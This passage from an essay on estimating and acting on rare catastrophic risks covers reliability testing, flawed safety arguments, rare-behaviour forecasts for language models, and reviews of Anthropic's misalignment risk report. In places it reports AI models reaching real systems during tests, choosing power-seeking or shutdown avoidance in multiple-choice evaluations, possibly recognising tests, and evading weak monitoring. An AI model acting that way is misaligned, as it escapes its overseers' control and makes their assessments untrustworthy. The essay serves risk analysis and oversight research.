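$$\frac{1}{3{,}000\times 1{,}000{,}000}\approx 3.3\times10^{-10}$$

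or about 3.3 in ten billion. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about nine billion harmless test uses. The Bayesian estimates need fewer, about three billion with the uniform prior and 1.5 billion with Jeffreys', but even 1.5 billion is 1,500 times as many uses as the developer is planning for.

A more affordable test shows very little. After a million harmless test uses, the chance of at least one disaster in the next million is 50% under the uniform prior and 29% under Jeffreys'. Littlewood and Strigini, who study software reliability, found the same even odds for running time. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has this chance of running for another $t$ hours:

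$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Their main example was civil aircraft, where the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Before such an observer could give a program an even chance of running another billion hours without failure, they would have to watch it run perfectly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The requirement is reasonable because, even when it is met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

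Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that show up often are removed first. Littlewood and Strigini report that after a command and control system's 40th failure, its total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the developer needs another long run without failures to trust the repaired system.

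Computers have since made testing much cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests. The main doubt is then whether the test itself can be trusted, including the program that checks the results. This doubt is serious for a test of nine billion AI outputs, because no team of people could read them all. If the checking program can't recognise a certain kind of harm, running more tests won't reveal it.

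They also denied having set a fixed limit on how reliable anyone can show a system to be, although others often attributed one to them, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

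### Where else the number can come from

One possible source of evidence is the developer's record with earlier products. If all $n$ products made with a method have been sound, the uniform prior gives the next one a chance of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of being sound. After ten successes, there is therefore still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product is bad. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar software products are.

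Very strong claims therefore need strong prior beliefs, and experts can rarely justify a complete prior for $q$. They may be willing to make a more limited statement, such as "I am 99% sure that the chance of failure is at most one in a million per use." Conservative Bayesian inference combines such a statement with the least favourable assumptions about everything it leaves open. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out the approach for an expert who is less than certain of a claim. In the example, the least favourable assumption is that the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next use could then be as high as about 1%, nearly all of it from the expert's doubt.

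Testing helps a great deal here, because a system that always fails would fail the first test. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that the developer's system has no dangerous defect at all, and the system then passes a million tests. Let $s$ be the chance that a defective system gets through a million uses without a disaster. To do damage, it must survive the million tests and then fail in the next million uses, so the chance of disaster is

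$$\frac{0.1\,s(1-s)}{0.9+0.1\,s}$$

This is largest when $s$ is about one half, where it is roughly 2.6%. That is far better than the 50% from the uniform prior but is still enough to make the pause the best choice. Getting below 1 in 3,000 would take nearly 120 million harmless tests, or an expert who was 99.87% sure from the start. (Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others later applied this kind of reasoning to road tests of self-driving cars.)

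It is unclear whether anyone can justify the initial 90%. Littlewood and Strigini think good engineering practice is evidence that a program has no faults, but they complain that the industry has collected little data on how often such practice succeeds. For example, nobody had kept count of how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

Near misses can also help estimate the chance of harm. If a system attempts something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, and a safeguard fails to stop one attempt in 1,000, the chance of harm is 1 in 10 million per use. Estimating each rate separately takes far fewer trials than estimating their product directly. But multiplying them is valid only if the safeguard works as well on real attempts as on test attempts, and it often doesn't. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in experiments where separate teams wrote programs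 to do the same job. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because an input that makes one program fail is likely to be difficult for the others too.

People also have to notice the near misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the AI company's models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth because it had overlooked another set of transcripts of runs with internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. The first stage of that search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts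 for closer review, so dividing four by 481 million would not give the incident rate.

If this evidence is too thin, the probability has to come from expert judgment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 after engineers warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but the paper argues that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is also an option. That is a fair defence of using rough estimates, though they remain imprecise.

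### Errors in the safety argument

Sometimes experts do produce a very small number, by calculation instead of by testing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let $f$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, $u$ the chance of disaster if it is sound, and $v$ the chance of disaster if it is flawed. The probability that matters for the decision is

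$$(1-f)\,u+f\,v$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Multiplying the two gives one in a million. The reader's estimate should therefore be about a thousand times the report's, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

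A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

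Some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One influential study put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, would produce a dangerous form of matter at below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far higher than the study's estimate. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. The argument was therefore flawed, even though their corrected estimate was lower, at below one in a trillion per year.

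Physicists published no probability for a black hole disaster at the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, put it at less than 1 in $10^{40}$ at a conference. No one can be that confident in an argument about untested physics. The published case for safety was stronger than the number because it had three layers. Black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge that would have made those produced by cosmic rays dangerous too. If both claims were wrong, dangerous black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of layering, along with independent recalculation and a "red team" that tries to show the danger is real.

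"Probing the Improbable" argues that the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was still incomplete. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The paper finds no good reason to assume that the chance was that low.

That conditional probability is the weak point in applying their method, because nobody can observe it. If the safety argument fails, people are left with whatever they believed before they read it. A disaster from strange matter, for example, requires the matter to be stable, the collider to produce it with a negative charge, and it to react readily with ordinary matter. Many physicists would put the chance of all that well below 0.15% without any safety report. Ord and colleagues also address the objection that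 an error might equally mean the true risk is lower. They reply that an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall, so doubt can change it appreciably only by raising it.

For the developer, the correction matters at much less extreme probabilities. Suppose the safety team puts the chance of a severe defect at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 5% chance of a severe defect. The overall chance is then about 1 in 2,000. Releasing to everyone has an expected loss of 5.0, compared with 3.5 for a staged release, so the developer should stage the release. Using the team's own estimate, the developer would have released to everyone.

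### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers can estimate how likely a language model was to give a harmful answer even when it gave a harmless one. The model's words are sampled at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the share of harmful answers the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by repeating the query or by calculating the model's probability of producing a particular harmful text. Even if a thousand queries all produced refusals, these estimates can show which were most likely to produce a harmful answer.

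Their method extrapolates from the worst queries. It converts each elicitation probability $p_i$ into a score,

$$\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$$

which rises as the query becomes more dangerous. Above a certain level, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. The increase from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 then predicts the worst in 100,000.

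To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all now old. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The first method's average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of its misses must have been very large. It did better with more data, and when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

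They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether different instructions from a business customer would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But the questions were artificial, and a model that picks a bad answer may not behave that way in real work.

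These forecasts are much better than counting failures, but they don't settle the developer's choice. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations up to a factor of 1,000, which would take the developer from 1,000 test queries to the planned million uses. Staging is best only for probabilities from 1 in 3,000 to 0.7%, a factor of 21, so a tenfold error in either direction can easily change the decision. The forecasts also depend on future queries resembling the test queries, which is unlikely if attackers adapt to the model.

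Later work found that this assumption can fail badly. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts that people had marked as toxic, and the forecast underestimated the chance of an offensive opening word for all eleven models tested. A test set may lack a rare kind of input that users will eventually supply. The paper's remedy is to train a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two small experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and reduced the worst-case risk.

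*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, how to estimate the probability of a rare answer to a known query with less computation. The method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers often enough to study. It then uses importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would give such answers, giving each answer less weight the more likely the unsafe version is to produce it compared with the original. The method only works for queries the developer has already thought of.

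### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

These methods estimate how often a model does something that its developers can describe and recognise. It is harder to estimate the chance of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and may hide them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a chain of eight claims to argue that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. One stated limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

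The ratings are given in words: *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, reports that the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low". It also reports that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material, and retrospectively lowered its confidence about some chemical and biological risks. The gap is the kind of hidden flaw that Ord and colleagues had in mind.

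In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

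The review was also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. A later review with much more access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risk of AI speeding up AI research. It too concluded that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

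A decision maker needs a more precise estimate than "low". In the developer's example, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 might both be called low, but the first justifies release and the second a pause. METR's reason for agreeing will also stop applying as models become more capable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science is too immature for anyone to verify such claims properly. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment test may have learned only to do well on the test.

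### Risks that are hard to study

When nobody can test for a danger properly, its probability should stay close to where it started. Suppose a regulator has two suspected hazards and gives each a 10% chance of being real. A good test exists for one of them and detects it 99% of the time if it is real. The only test for the other detects it 10% of the time. Neither test gives false alarms. If the prior is $p$ and the test detects a real hazard with probability $d$, the posterior after a clean result is

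$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

A clean result lowers the estimated probability of the first hazard from 10% to about 0.1%, but that of the second only from 10% to 9.1%. The regulator should now worry far more about the second hazard, even though both initially seemed equally likely and there is still no evidence of harm from either.

When people begin with a short list of suspected dangers, most of which are not real, researchers can rule out most of the ones they are able to study and confirm the rest, which people can then do something about. The dangers that remain uncertain are likely to be mainly those that are hard to study. A lack of firm evidence for such a danger after years of discussion, which critics sometimes take as a sign that it is imaginary, counts against it only to the extent that research would have found the danger if it were real. METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would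 detect misalignment if it were present, so a reassuring result from those methods should lower the probability of misalignment only a little.

The argument keeps a probability from falling, but it can't justify starting at 10%. If someone invents a danger that no test could detect, its probability will stay wherever that person set it. The prior needs its own support, such as a known mechanism or a record of similar cases. Without that, the regulator's 9.1% is little more than the original guess.

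## How small a probability justifies acting

An estimate of the chance of harm is useful only if the decision maker knows how high it has to be before a precaution is worth taking. That level is the action threshold, and it depends on three numbers. Let $C$ be the cost of the precaution, $L$ the loss if the harm occurs, and $e$ the share of the risk that the precaution removes. Going ahead has an expected loss of $pL$. Taking the precaution has an expected loss of $C+(1-e)pL$, because the decision maker pays for it in any case and still bears whatever risk it leaves. The precaution is therefore better when

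$$p>\frac{C}{eL}$$

If release and the pause are the only options, the pause costs 10 and removes the whole risk of losing 10,000, so its threshold is 1 in 1,000. If it removed only half the risk, the threshold would be 1 in 500. Staging costs 3 and removes 90% of the risk, so the formula gives 3/9,000, or 1 in 3,000, as before.

### False alarms that are worth their cost

With a threshold this low, most precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a developer pauses 1,000 systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe defect. On average, 999 of the pauses are false alarms. The pauses cost 10,000 in total, and the one disaster they prevent would also have cost 10,000, so the developer breaks even at the threshold. If the chance is 2 in 1,000, then 998 of the pauses are still false alarms, but together the pauses save 10,000 more than they cost. The developer can't make only the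 two useful pauses, because all the systems look alike beforehand.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same arithmetic to explain why coughing, vomiting and panic so often occur when nothing is seriously wrong. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of its flights will be false alarms, but this is the share only for noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so the overall share is lower. Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, extends the comparison to several harms by weighting each by its probability and adding them up. If the noise has a 0.6% chance of coming from a lion and a 0.6% chance of coming from an equally dangerous leopard, neither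 chance alone would justify running, but the two together do.

Doctors can often suppress a cough or a fever safely, since the body's response is usually stronger than it needs to be. But this occasionally does serious harm, as when patients get pneumonia after surgery because drugs have suppressed their coughing too much. Engineers deliberately accept false alarms. Johnson et al. (2013) point out that smoke alarms sometimes go off for burnt toast because their makers want to avoid the much worse error of missing a fire.

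The aim is to minimise the total harm from errors, even if that means making more of them. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, give the example of a winnower, a machine that blows chaff away from wheat. If losing wheat is worse than leaving chaff behind, the farmer should run the blower slowly, even though a higher speed would make fewer errors.

### How strong a warning has to be

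A developer who starts with a prior of 1 in 10,000 is well below the pause's threshold. How strong a warning sign would justify a pause? The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. Bayes' rule is then

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\frac{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{danger})}{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{safety})}$$

The last term, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the sign is if the system is defective than if it is safe. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the threshold odds are 1 to 999, so the ratio has to be at least 9,999/999, or about 10.

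A sign can pass this test even if it is usually wrong. Suppose an automated check raises an alert for 60% of defective systems and 5% of safe ones, a ratio of 12. Among a million systems, about 100 are defective. The check catches 60 of these and raises a false alert for about 50,000 safe systems, so the chance of a defect after an alert is 1 in 834. Pausing after every alert costs about 500,000 and prevents losses of 600,000.

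If the developer can also stage the release, staging becomes better than full release after a sign that is about 3.3 times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Pausing becomes better than staging only if the sign is about 70 times more likely.

### Where to set the alarm

Many warnings are readings on a scale, such as the density of smoke in a room, and someone has to choose the reading at which the alarm sounds. Signal detection theory is the study of that choice. Readings tend to be higher when the danger is real, but some safe readings are higher than some dangerous ones. A lower cutoff therefore catches more real dangers and also causes more false alarms. The cutoff with the smallest expected loss is the reading $x$ at which

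$$\frac{f(x\mid\text{danger})}{f(x\mid\text{safety})}=\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{extra loss from a false alarm}}{\text{extra loss from a miss}}$$

where $f$ is how densely readings occur around $x$ in each case. For the developer, the right-hand side is $9{,}999\times 10/9{,}990$, which is again about 10.

Suppose a building's sprinklers cause damage of 1 whenever they go off, a fire they don't put out causes damage of 400, and 1% of sensor readings come from fires. Readings with and without a fire follow bell curves with the same spread, centred two standard deviations apart. The table compares the best cutoff with the one that produces the fewest errors and the two an owner would choose after overestimating or underestimating the odds of fire by a factor of 20.

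| Cutoff | Fires missed | Safe readings that set off the sprinklers | Decisions that are wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest expected loss | 4.5% | 38% | 38% | 0.57 |
| Fewest errors | 90% | 0.05% | 1% | 3.61 |
| Odds overestimated | 0.07% | 88% | 88% | 0.89 |
| Odds underestimated | 42% | 3.6% | 4% | 1.73 |

The alarm cutoff with the fewest errors is right 99% of the time, but it misses nine in ten fires, so it leads to over six times the losses of the best cutoff, the one with the lowest losses. With the best cutoff, more than 97% of alarms are false.

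The owner loses an extra 0.32 on average by overestimating the odds and an extra 1.16 by underestimating them. Running the sprinklers every time would lose 1 on average and having no sprinklers would lose 4, so too much caution can do less damage than too little. Overestimating is the worse error for a developer whose true chance of a defect is 1 in 10,000, because always pausing loses 10 and always releasing loses an average of 1. An estimate twenty times too high would lead that developer to pause and lose 9 more than necessary, whereas one twenty times too low would do no harm.

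In *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) use signal detection to defend the Rio version of the precautionary principle. They argue that when a miss would do enough harm and the evidence is weak enough, the best policy is to intervene whatever the reading. If the right-hand side of the formula is 0.5 and the two bell curves are only 0.2 standard deviations apart, only about 1 in 2,600 readings from safe cases is low enough to justify doing nothing. Intervention already had the lower expected loss before the reading, and a reading from a poor instrument rarely changes that.

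Kaivanto and Kwon contrast this with the fixed 5% rate of false alarms in conventional trials. The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended that figure in the 1920s partly because it was convenient, and his printed tables saved space by giving only a few such levels. They think the Rio wording compensates for the gap between this convention and what policymakers need. Their defence doesn't cover the stronger versions of the principle or every conceivable threat. It applies only when the danger is probable enough, given its size, to justify intervention before the weak evidence comes in.

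### Large responses and inflated beliefs

None of these precautions requires anyone to exaggerate the danger. McKay and Efferson distinguish biased behaviour, in which people make one kind of error much more often than another, from biased belief, in which their probability estimates differ systematically from what the evidence supports. They imagine a man who will approach a woman in a bar if he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that she is interested. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets and be wrong 98% of the time, so his behaviour is heavily biased even though his beliefs are accurate.

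If $z$ is the extra loss from a miss divided by the extra loss from a false alarm, the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile is

$$\frac{1}{1+z}$$

The threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and 10% when a miss is nine times as bad. For the developer choosing between release and the pause, $z$ is 9,990/10, or 999, so the threshold is again 1 in 1,000.

An observer can't tell from a pause alone whether the developer overestimates the danger. The developer may think a defect is likely, or unlikely but very damaging. McKay and Efferson show that infinitely many combinations of beliefs about probabilities and losses can produce the same behaviour. Critics who suspect an over-reaction need to ask for the developer's estimates of the probability and the loss separately.

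Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tested the distinction with a model and an experiment. When one error had worse consequences than the other, people made the less serious error more often and so made the more serious one less often. The researchers also tried to trigger a suspected bias towards seeing deliberate agents at work, but this had no detectable effect on choices. These results are decent evidence that unequal consequences can produce lopsided choices by themselves, but weaker evidence against biased beliefs in general, because the researchers made only one attempt to trigger one bias.

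Inflating a probability to encourage caution hides differences between dangers. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, describes two new pesticides. Early results suggest that one is very likely to cause cancer but don't suggest this about the other. A regulator who assumes the worst about both until the evidence is conclusive would spend as much effort controlling the second as the first. With even rough estimates of 90% and 40%, the regulator could direct more effort to the more dangerous chemical.

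A theorem in *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) provides another reason. A person updates a prior after receiving private evidence, and an adversary who knows the prior and how the person updates, but not the evidence, wants that person to lose as much as possible. After the evidence arrives, the adversary offers a set of bets, and the person may take one or decline them all for a payoff of zero. Someone who over-reacts moves further from the prior than Bayes' rule allows, while someone who under-reacts moves in the right direction but not far enough. The theorem is that the adversary can make an over-reacting person's expected loss as large as desired, but can't make an under-reacting person lose anything on average.

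Suppose a warning sign should raise a developer's estimate of the chance of a defect from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, but the developer over-reacts and raises it to 1 in 100. The adversary offers a contract that costs 50 and pays 10,000 if there is a defect. After the sign, the contract is worth 10, but the developer values it at 100 and buys it, losing 40 on average. Without the sign, the developer values it at less than 1 and declines, so no expected gain offsets the loss. The adversary can raise the average loss to 40,000 by multiplying the price and the payout by 1,000.

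Now suppose the developer under-reacts and raises the chance only to 1 in 2,000. The adversary could offer a fee of 7 for the developer's promise to pay 10,000 if there is a defect. After the sign, the developer thinks the promise costs 5 when it really costs 10, so accepting loses 3 on average. But the developer would also accept the offer without the sign, when the promise costs less than 1. The average cost across both cases is 1, so the developer gains 6 on average. In general, any bet that hurts an under-reacting person after one piece of evidence must help them after another, and the gain is at least as large as the loss.

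The theorem is a good argument against inflating probabilities, but it gives little reason to ignore warnings. It guarantees only that someone who under-reacts does no worse than if they had declined every bet. If declining means releasing the system as planned, the developer may still suffer the disaster. Someone who ignored all evidence would also be safe from the adversary. Real risks, unlike the adversary's bets, aren't designed around people's mistakes.

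*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) identifies the worst result of under-reaction as a false negative, a failure to act on good evidence. Suppose a person starts at 50%, should act above 60%, and sees evidence that justifies 62.5%. If they move only half as far as the evidence warrants, they reach 56.25% and do not act. When the harm is rare and severe, a false negative is the more harmful error. Accurate updating avoids this error and is also safe from the adversary, so caution should be applied when setting the threshold.

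### Probability neglect

People do sometimes sincerely overreact to unlikely harms. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser blame strong emotions for probability neglect, the tendency to disregard how likely a bad outcome is. Their main evidence includes an experiment in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of a $20 penalty, the typical answers were $1 and $18.

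The shock became 99 times as likely, but the price people offered to avoid it rose by less than half. If $10 is a fair price for avoiding an almost certain shock, then avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth about 10 cents, and people offered about 70 times that. The experiment alone can't show which of the two prices was wrong. People whose reaction hardly varies with probability will do too much about very unlikely dangers, too little about more likely ones, or both.

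In the same paper, Rottenstreich and Hsee also reported that emotionally attractive options appeal to people more when they are uncertain than when they are guaranteed. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate this in *Many Labs 2* and found a small difference in the opposite direction (an odds ratio of 0.87), according to *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's replication database. This casts some doubt on the general theory, but the replication didn't test the prices for avoiding shocks. In other experiments, people chose the option with the higher expected value less often when the outcomes were emotional.

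Von Beringe and Whitmeyer cite research finding that people mostly under-react to evidence in simple experiments that state the prior and the strength of the evidence. They also cite surveys in which professional forecasters, households and investors over-react to news.

Government agencies may have the opposite problem from frightened individuals. Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that US agencies neglect catastrophic risks. Some of the climate models behind the government's estimate of the damage from carbon emissions left out extreme warming. He found no public regulatory assessment that tried to put a value on reducing pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or regulating AI systems with hostile or misaligned aims. The Supreme Court has also let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances.

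He offers several explanations. People tend to ignore small probabilities and events they haven't experienced. Whoever pays to prevent a pandemic gets only a small part of the benefit, and voters don't reward politicians for averting a disaster fifty years away. The evidence dates from 2022, and a missing assessment doesn't prove that an agency spends too little. Still, an agency that has never estimated $p$ or $L$ can't know whether it is above or below the threshold.

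The two bodies of evidence are compatible. People fear a harm most when they can picture it, and agencies deal most readily with harms that have already happened. A disaster nobody has seen could therefore easily get too little attention until something makes it vivid, and too much afterwards. Neither tendency shows whether a particular precaution is excessive.

### What risk aversion adds

The threshold so far treats a loss of 10,000 as exactly 1,000 times as bad as a loss of 10. If the figures are amounts of money, that may be wrong, because the last of a firm's money matters more to it than the first. Suppose the developer has assets of $W$ and judges outcomes by the utility formula in Weitzman's theorem, with a risk aversion $\alpha$ of 2. A pause that removes all the danger is then worthwhile when

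$$p>\frac{C}{L}\times\frac{W-L}{W-C}$$

A developer with assets of a million has a threshold of about 1 in 1,010, almost the same as before. With assets of 11,000, a disaster would leave only 1,000, and the threshold falls to about 1 in 11,000. The prior of 1 in 10,000 is above that threshold, so this developer should pause even without a warning sign.

Risk aversion can count against a precaution that removes only part of the risk, because the precaution's cost matters more to people left with very little after a disaster. Suppose the assets are 10,015 and the pause removes half the risk. A disaster after release leaves the developer with 15, while a disaster despite the pause leaves 5, which is three times as bad under the same formula. Halving the chance of disaster doesn't make up for that, so the pause is worse however likely the defect is.

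The adjustment also makes sense only for losses stated in money or a similar unit. If the 10,000 already measures how bad the disaster would be, as it does in the developer's table, adding risk aversion counts the same concern twice.

As risk aversion becomes infinite, the decision rule becomes minimax loss. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term effect that the trials missed. Minimax loss rules out the drug. If the hidden effect would harm five million patients, the expected number harmed is 50. Only strong risk aversion or a very severe effect would justify giving up thousands of saved lives to avoid that expected harm.

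### When an apparent over-reaction is correct

The expected-loss rule can justify a response that looks out of proportion to the danger when the following conditions hold. Each can fail in ways that are easy to overlook.

1. The precaution is cheap compared with the loss. Tomasik argues that waiting costs little in the case of a radically new technology, because people can use it for billions of years if it works. But the price of a single delay may leave out other costs, such as the loss of trust after repeated false alarms. If a pause really costs 100 instead of 10, its threshold rises to 1 in 100.

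2. The loss is as large as people claim. An estimate of $L$ that is ten times too high makes the threshold ten times too low. Phillips-Robins points out that the estimates behind enormous claimed benefits are often very uncertain, so a policymaker should rely less on them and more on how similar policies have turned out. In some models, the expected benefit of a policy even falls as the claimed benefit grows.

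3. The evidence really takes the probability above the threshold. Two independent warnings, each four times likelier under danger, would raise the developer's estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 630, enough for a pause if staging is impossible. If the second warning only repeats the first, the estimate is about 1 in 2,500 and the pause isn't justified.

4. No cheaper precaution would do most of the work. After the automated alert, release has an expected loss of 12 and the pause 10, so pausing looks sensible until the developer considers staging, which has an expected loss of 4.2.

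5. The precaution doesn't create a comparable danger. If a pause itself had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 10,000, its full cost would be 20 and its threshold 1 in 500.

6. The precaution removes the danger instead of postponing it. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, model an animal that must build up food reserves before it can breed. It dies if it forages while a predator is near or if its food runs out. When the chance of a predator rises from 5% to 20% and stays there, the animal should need a stronger sign of danger before it flees, because hiding uses up food and forces it to face the same danger later with less in reserve. The ordinary result returns if the danger is likely to pass soon or if hiding uses up no food.

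## Choosing when no probability can be trusted

An action threshold helps only someone who has a probability to compare with it. Suppose the developer's safety team won't give a single figure for the chance of a severe defect, but will say it lies between 1 and 5 in 10,000. A staged release becomes better than a full release at 1 in 3,000 (about 3.3 in 10,000), which is inside that range. The developer should therefore release to everyone if the low end is right and stage the release if the high end is right, but the team has no view on which is closer to the truth.

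### Rules for a range of probabilities

Taking the midpoint is the easiest response, but it relies on a single probability, and the team has already said that it can't defend one. At the midpoint of 3 in 10,000, release has an expected loss of 3.0, staging 3.3 and the pause 10, so using it would favor release.

Gamma-minimax uses the whole range instead. Gamma, written $\Gamma$, is the set of priors that the decision maker takes seriously. The decision maker works out each action's expected loss under every prior in the set, notes the largest, and takes the action for which that figure is smallest:

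$$\min_a \max_{\pi\in\Gamma} \sum_s \pi(s)\,L(a,s)$$

| Action | Expected loss at 1 in 10,000 | At 3 in 10,000 | At 5 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Stage | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Pause | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The worst expected losses are 5.0 for release, 3.5 for staging and 10 for the pause, so the developer stages the release.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows that the expected-loss rule and minimax loss are the two extremes of Gamma-minimax. Gamma-minimax is the expected-loss rule when $\Gamma$ contains one prior, and minimax loss when $\Gamma$ contains every possible prior. In the second case, the worst prior for each action makes that action's worst scenario certain. The developer would also stage under the version of Gamma-minimax that uses regret, since the worst expected regrets are almost the same as the worst expected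 losses.

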